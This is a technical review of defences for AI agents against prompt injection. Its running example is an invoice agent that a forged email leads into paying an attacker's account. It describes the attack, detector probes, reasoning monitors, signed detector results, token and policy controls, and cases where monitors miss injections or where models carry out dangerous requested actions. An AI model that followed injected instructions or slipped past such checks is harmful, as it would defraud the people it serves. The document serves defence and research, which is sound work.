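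*BASIS* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. It reports that a probe trained to detect injections did so with an AUROC of 1.000, but the same probe's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

Results also vary with the format of the prompt. Across all attacks, the probe from Dong and colleagues scored 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, well below its results on AgentDojo. The comparison is a stress test with adapted detectors and strengthened attacks, so it doesn't rank the original methods. Still, it gives companies good reason to test a detector on their own agent's prompts before relying on it.

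Invoices are also difficult for detectors of influence because the email legitimately supplies the amount and the invoice number. A detector would have to separate this legitimate influence from influence over the payee. MindGuard does so only partly, because it divides up the call but treats all the arguments together.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. A person or a second model can read this text and stop the call. In March, the invoice agent might write, "The email says the merchant has changed banks, so I will update the record and pay the new account." A monitor given the company's rule could block the payment based on that sentence alone.

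This works because a deceived model has no reason to hide anything, so its reasoning may accurately describe a decision based on a false claim. But in April the model would write only that the record lists 9027, which is also accurate but contains no sign of the fraud.

Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning of Qwen3-8B at 634 points where the model had read an injection and their probe had flagged it. According to the breakdown Gupta and Tembey cite, the model recognized the risk in writing but took no defensive action in 47.0 percent of cases, and didn't discuss the risk at all in another 30.9 percent. A monitor that looked only for expressions of suspicion would have missed the cases where the model didn't discuss the risk, and if it took suspicion as a sign of safety, it would also have misjudged the cases where the model saw the risk and did nothing. When the reasoning did lead to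 a proper defense, the attack failed 92.9 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

It is harder to establish whether the text reflects the computation behind the action. Gupta and Tembey describe a case in which researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates hidden states into words, on Claude Opus 4.5. The model's internal state represented suspicious search results as a prompt injection, but its output did not mention this. The case shows that the written record can omit something the model has represented, though one example can't show how often this happens.

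There is also evidence that the text of a model's reasoning affects what it does next. Dong and colleagues built a defense that inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score is high. The success rate of a difficult set of attacks fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The share of normal tasks completed rose from 65.6 to 69.1 percent on the smaller model and fell from 92.4 to 89.7 percent on the larger one. These results don't show that a model's own reasoning mentions everything that influenced its action.

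Reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A company that relies on a reasoning monitor should therefore measure its detection rate again whenever it adopts a new model.

### Signing a detector's result

Attestation can make a detector's result harder to fake. Suppose the company runs an open-weight model and a probe together in a TEE. Before each payment, the software could sign a statement that contains:

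- a hash of the full context;
- the measurements of the model and the probe, including the layer that the probe reads;
- the probe's score and the threshold;
- a hash of the proposed tool call;
- the payments service's nonce.

The payments service could then verify that this probe ran on this context and returned, for example, a score of 0.12 against a threshold of 0.5. An intruder outside the TEE couldn't change the score, skip the test or reuse a good result from another invoice. Without the hash of the tool call, an agent could present a clean score from one step with a payment from another.

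The signature certifies that the test took place, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. If the probe misses the March email, the TEE will still sign the low score, and the payments service will receive a wrong result with a valid signature.

The payments service therefore also needs the detector's error rates, measured on the company's own agent, to decide how much weight to give the score. Whoever maintains the reference values should record the test data along with the probe's hash. A probe trained only on the standard AgentDojo data and one trained with harmless look-alikes could both have a valid signature, although the first would flag far more harmless emails.

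### When the provider hides the model's internals

Most of these methods require access to hidden states or attention, which customers don't get when they use a model through a provider's interface. SVIP is similarly restricted, because it works only for models with public weights and needs the provider to return the extra vector.

The provider can run a detector itself. Wang and colleagues designed MindGuard mainly for this use, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool results in many of its products. The customer benefits from the screening but has to trust the provider's account of it, unless the provider runs the model and the detector in a TEE and signs the result.

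A small open-weight model could also read the same text. When Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the transcripts of other models' runs, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on the models that produced them. A company could run such a reader in its own TEE and attest the result. But the score would show how Qwen3-8B represents the text, not whether the hidden model is following the injection.

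*DriftNet* (2026) looks for attacks in the log of the agent's run and uses no internal signals, so it works on closed models without changes. An ordinary text filter may also be enough for a first screening. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on their improved data, and it separated AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean cases at least as well as their probe did. In new applications, with a threshold carried over from the training applications, the filter caught 38 percent of successful attacks and the probe caught 82 percent. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the filter caught 87 percent and the probe 74 percent. A company that can't see inside its model would therefore do better to set the filter's threshold on its own invoices.

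## Deciding what to authorize on incomplete evidence

A filter with a well-chosen threshold still misses some attacks. Suppose it passes the forged March email. The payments service then receives a request to pay 9027, along with a valid credential, a passing report on the platform and a low detector score. The service has to make, refuse or hold the payment without proof that the agent is following the finance department's wishes.

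### What a login token leaves out

Many services authorize their callers with OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues an access token and the service accepts requests that carry it. The token lists the caller's identity, the caller's permissions and an expiry time. Suppose the invoice agent gets a one-hour token at 9:00 and reads the forged email at 9:01. The server signed the token before the email arrived, so the token contains no information about the email, and the agent can use the token for another 59 minutes.

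Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage. A community group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, had seen production systems that stored tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a lifetime of minutes for most operations. But an agent as fast as those on Omega can make about 180 model requests in five minutes. A hijacked agent can also get a new token when the old one expires, because its own credentials still work.

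Otsuka and colleagues describe several mechanisms that add checks after login. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, prevents a thief from using a copied token:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorization server ties the access token to the public key.
3. The software signs every request with the private key.
4. The payments service checks both the token and the signature.

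Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. But in the March fraud, nobody steals a token. The agent's own software signs the request to pay 9027, and the signature is correct.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), from the OpenID Foundation, shortens the delay between a company withdrawing access and services enforcing the withdrawal. The authorization server sends an event to every subscribed service, so the payments service doesn't have to wait for the token to expire. This helps only after somebody has discovered the hijack. The agent also needs its own credentials so that the company can revoke its access without locking out an employee. Members of the OpenID Foundation group report that some private equity firms' AI assistants log in as partners, and that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

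A per-call policy check compares each tool call with a set of rules before the call runs. It can inspect the payee, which the other mechanisms ignore:

| Mechanism | Problem it repairs | Effect on the payment to 9027 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | old credentials remain usable for months | little, because the agent can get a new token |
| DPoP | a thief uses a copied token | none, because the agent signs the request itself |
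| CAEP | services accept a token after the company withdraws access | stops later payments once somebody discovers the hijack |
| Per-call policy check | a token allows more than the task needs | stops the payment if the policy lists the permitted accounts |

### Matching the approved request to the payment

A correct decision is useless if the agent's software then does something else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, distinguish three connections that a system has to prove:

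- Identity binding connects a request to a particular agent.
- Request binding connects an authorization to one particular request.
- Execution binding connects the authorized request to the action that actually runs.

They propose that an agent attach a zero-knowledge proof to each request. The proof would show that the request satisfies the policy without revealing private details, such as the agent's spending authority. It covers four conditions:

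R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The service sees the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a nonce and a timestamp. If someone changed the payee after the agent made the proof, the request's hash would change and the proof would fail.

The prototype took about 352 milliseconds to generate a proof and 309 to verify one, including program startup. It binds the proof to the agent and to a hash of the agent's plan, but not yet to the context or the execution. The security arguments are sketches, and no independent party has audited the cryptographic circuit.

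Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call the separation between these bindings a central open problem. Software computes the proof from a description of the action before the action happens, so the proof cannot control what happens next. They suggest that a TEE or signed execution receipts might supply the missing evidence. The context can also change between the check and the action. For example, the finance department might remove an account from its confirmed list after the check but before the payment.

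This gap is easier to close for payments than for most other actions, because the service that checks the request can also carry it out. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway with two modes. By default, the gateway returns a verdict and leaves the agent's software to run the call, so a compromised agent could run a different one. In the optional mode, the gateway forwards the approved call itself and adds the credential the call needs only after approval. The payments service should do the same. It should also read the list of confirmed accounts and record the payment in a single database transaction, so that nobody can change the list in between.

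### Revoking access when a detector raises an alarm

There is less agreement about what the service should check. Otsuka and colleagues propose adding anomaly detection to credential validation, so that a hijacked agent loses its access automatically. The best argument for this is that nobody can write a rule for every kind of misuse. A rule about payees wouldn't stop the invoice agent from emailing the supplier list to a stranger, but a detector might flag the email because the agent had never written to that address. With CAEP, one detection could also cut the agent off from every service it uses. Otsuka and colleagues present this as a research direction and have no design or test results yet.

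One obstacle is that hijacks are probably rare. Assume that a payments service receives 1,000,000 requests from agents and 100 of them come from hijacked agents. Its detector catches 95 percent of the hijacked requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones:

| Request | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

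Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94 percent. In general, if h is the share of requests that are hijacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

Catching more hijacks would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 0.99 percent of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 clean requests. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 31,500 clean cases with no false alarms, while MindGuard's test, described earlier, had 479 clean cases.

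If the service revoked a credential after every flag, it would interrupt about 105 clean requests for each hijack it stopped. Having a person review each flag for five minutes instead would take 841 hours.

The service can make the flags more useful by running the detector only on riskier requests. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests would pay a new account, and all 100 hijacks are among them. On those requests alone, the detector would raise 194 flags, and 95 of them, or 49 percent, would be correct. That is about 50 times the detector's precision on all million requests.

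A limit on the amount also changes the result. Assume that each hijacked payment would take 10,000 euros, that staff stop every hijacked payment the detector flags, and that a cap would reduce the loss to 500 euros per hijack:

| Protection | Hijacks that succeed | Loss per hijack | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |
| Detector | 5 | 10,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
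| Cap | 100 | 500 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Detector and cap | 5 | 500 euros | 2,500 euros |

With these figures, the cap alone saves as much as the detector alone. The cap raises no false alarms, but somebody has to release every legitimate payment above 500 euros. Like the limits on orders, it has to apply to totals, here the total paid to each payee over a period.

Each extra forged email gives a thief another chance to get past the detector, but it doesn't raise a cap on the total.

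### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Another approach is to assume that every model can be hijacked and to restrict what it can do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) adopt the strongest form of this assumption, requiring a system to stay within limits even if an attacker writes every word of the model's output. Even then, the agent must not exceed its explicitly granted authority or use a stolen credential on another workload, and it must leave a traceable record. Software outside the model therefore has to make every authorization decision.

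They first built a typical agent system, which gave the agent one broad token, passed the same token to its helper agents and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks on it succeeded: misuse of legitimate authority, token theft, an attempt to gain more permissions, and a compromised helper. They also examined three popular frameworks for building agents, running LangGraph with a script in place of the model and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None limits an agent's authority by default, so the developer has to add the limits.

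Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that sits between agents and tools. Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper to read one PDF. The broker issues the helper a new token that covers only that file, expires soon and works only with the helper's workload identity. If a hidden instruction in the PDF hijacks the helper, it still can't make a payment, because a new token can narrow the original authority but never widen it.

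The team ran 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper with an ordinary token could perform all 8,100, while one behind the broker could perform an average of 1.5. The broker blocked the four original attacks, resisted 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

These results mainly confirm that a prototype of about 160 lines works as designed. Each token carries an HMAC, so random forgeries should fail. The scenarios used no live model. The team works for the security vendor VotalAI and has not released the prototype. A stolen token worked if the attacker could present the victim's workload identity, and Unit 42 showed that an intruder with root access to a node can obtain that identity.

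Like any other rule about payments, the broker's would stop the transfer to 9027 only if the finance department's authorization listed the permitted accounts.

Kodathala tested a list of this kind on 20 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo's banking suite, using Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent on both models. The attacks had not succeeded on either model without a defense, so the test shows how the list disrupts legitimate work more clearly than how well it protects against attacks. Real companies regularly add suppliers and need a way to approve them.

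Kodathala's larger test shows why a company might not want to rely on the model to refuse. Kodathala ran 15 models five times through each of eight scenarios based on published agent incidents, and a model failed a scenario if it requested the dangerous action even once. Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in four each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in three. A content-safety classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the attacks were worded like ordinary requests. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous actions ran. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a policy that denies the caller those tools.

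The gateway also checks who is asking. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the agent has only the authority of whoever sent the latest verified message. In reconstructions of nine incidents, the full gateway blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only the calls' arguments blocked four. The other five involved impostors using tools that the real owner was allowed to use. Checking the sender would not help with the March email, because when a finance clerk asks the agent to pay the day's invoices, any payment the email causes runs under the clerk's authority.

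A policy check works only if every sensitive action goes through it. Kodathala found that two agent programs bypassed the gateway when their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web were left on. The remedy is to keep the credentials needed for lasting changes away from the agent, as Proof of Execution does.

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue more generally that even a perfectly well-behaved model needs external limits, because a company can give it more authority than intended. Their five primitives are ways to find the agents in use, identify them, authorize their actions, keep evidence that outsiders can check, and verify what each agent consists of. The last doesn't yet run in their system. The paper describes a product in private pilots at their company, Aurite AI, and reports no measured outcomes.

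Their system checks a kill switch before every action, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credential expires. They acknowledge that each action has to wait for a network call, a policy decision and a database write, and that each agent needs an extra container to manage its identity. They also acknowledge that if the policy service goes down, every agent that depends on it has to stop.

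Oswal and Cadeddu also report that one of their own verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status was "ready". The status depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces none. To catch this kind of failure, an automated test could send the payments service a request each morning to pay an unlisted account, and alert an engineer unless the service refuses.

They think simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent has only a few fixed actions, deals with no outside parties, and will never need to prove to anyone else what it did. The invoice agent meets only the first condition.

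### Asking a person to approve

A list of confirmed accounts will block some legitimate payments, and a person can decide which to release. The strongest argument for human approval is that a person can get evidence the attacker doesn't control. When a clerk phones the merchant on a known number, the answer doesn't depend on the email, the model or the agent's memory.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), another OpenID standard, lets an agent request approval when no one is logged in. The agent contacts the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user agrees. Otsuka and colleagues object that this cannot keep up with autonomous agents. The OpenID Foundation group also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex because an agent asks for permission hundreds or thousands of times per session. The group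 recommends that people set policies in advance and specify when the agent must stop and ask.

The warning is plausible, but it comes from practitioners' experience, and the group gives no figures for how often people approve a harmful request. A company can measure this by occasionally inserting a request with an invented account number. The test needs a fair number of requests, because clerks who rejected all 20 might still miss up to 14 percent of real harmful requests.

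The company can control the volume of approval requests. If a clerk spent one minute on each of the invoice agent's 200 daily payments, approval would take more than three hours a day, and most of the requests would look alike. If the clerk had to approve only new or changed accounts, perhaps two a week, the clerk would have time to make a phone call about each one.

If the model writes the explanation in the approval prompt, a forged email can influence what the clerk reads. Ordinary software should instead build the prompt from the payment request and the company's records, for example: "Merchant's confirmed account: 4410. Requested account: 9027. Source: outside email." The approval should cover only the requested account and amount, and the payments service should accept it only once.

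### What each kind of action should require

A company can combine these approaches. Fixed limits are the best foundation because they still work when the model is deceived and the detector misses the attack. People can handle the exceptions, and a detector can flag other payments for them to review. A flag should hold the payment rather than revoke the agent's credentials, since nearly all flags may be false.

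Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into tiered verification, which would reserve the strongest requirements for high-risk decisions. For the invoice agent, the tiers could depend on whether the company can undo an action:

| Kind of action | Example | Evidence to require | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | look up a purchase order | short-lived token tied to the agent's key; policy allows this data for this task | refuse the call |
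| Reversible | change a supplier's postal address | the same, plus a passing continuity check, a recorded source for the new value, and a saved copy of the old one | leave the old value in place |
| Irreversible | pay an invoice | all of the above where they apply, plus a confirmed account, enough money left on the order, an unused payment reference, and a platform report newer than the request | hold the payment for a person |
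| Irreversible and unusual | make the first payment to a new account, or exceed the cap | the same, plus a person's approval based on a call to the supplier | do not pay |

A read-only action can still cause harm. If the purchase-order tool runs on another company's server, a search query that contains the whole supplier list sends that list to the other company. The policy should treat any call that sends data outside the company as irreversible.

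An action can also stop being reversible. The company can correct a false account number in a supplier's record, but only until the agent uses it for a payment. Changing a supplier's account number should therefore require the same evidence as a first payment to the new account.

The table leaves out the model's identity and the detector's score. Proof of which model ran helps in investigating a fault, but a payment to a confirmed account within an open order is equally safe whichever model requested it. A high detector score can move an action down to a stricter row, but a low score should never move it up, because an attacker can design an email to get a low score.

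### The state of the standards

No standard yet specifies a table like this, and much of the work on authorizing agents is at an early stage. By April 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper listed authentication, authorization, non-repudiation, controls on prompt injection, and governance as areas of work, but did not explain how to implement any of them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an initiative in February to develop standards that let agents from different makers work together.

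The OpenID Foundation maintains CIBA and CAEP, but its March response to NIST is advice from a community group, not a standard. The response recommends that agents hold no permanent privileges and receive narrow permissions only when they need them. It also recommends a shared system to help services decide which issuers and tools to trust, and suggests the foundation's own OpenID Federation as one option.

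The foundation has also proposed on-behalf-of tokens, which name the user and the agent separately, so a payments service can see both. According to Otsuka and colleagues, these tokens work for a single step of delegation. As of April, no production-ready standard let a service trace a longer chain of agents back to the person who started it.

The IETF's agent-authentication draft, AIMS, would combine SPIFFE identities, OAuth and new tokens that the agent signs for each request. In April, it was an individual submission to an IETF working group, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". Anyone building on it should check for a later version. The approach is practical, since the payments company Block already uses the same combination in production.

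The Model Context Protocol revised its authorization rules on July 28, 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi find that the new rules restrict a token to one server, so a malicious server can't reuse it elsewhere. The rules don't require permissions to shrink when one agent delegates to another. Many operators haven't adopted basic protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live servers in which more than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.
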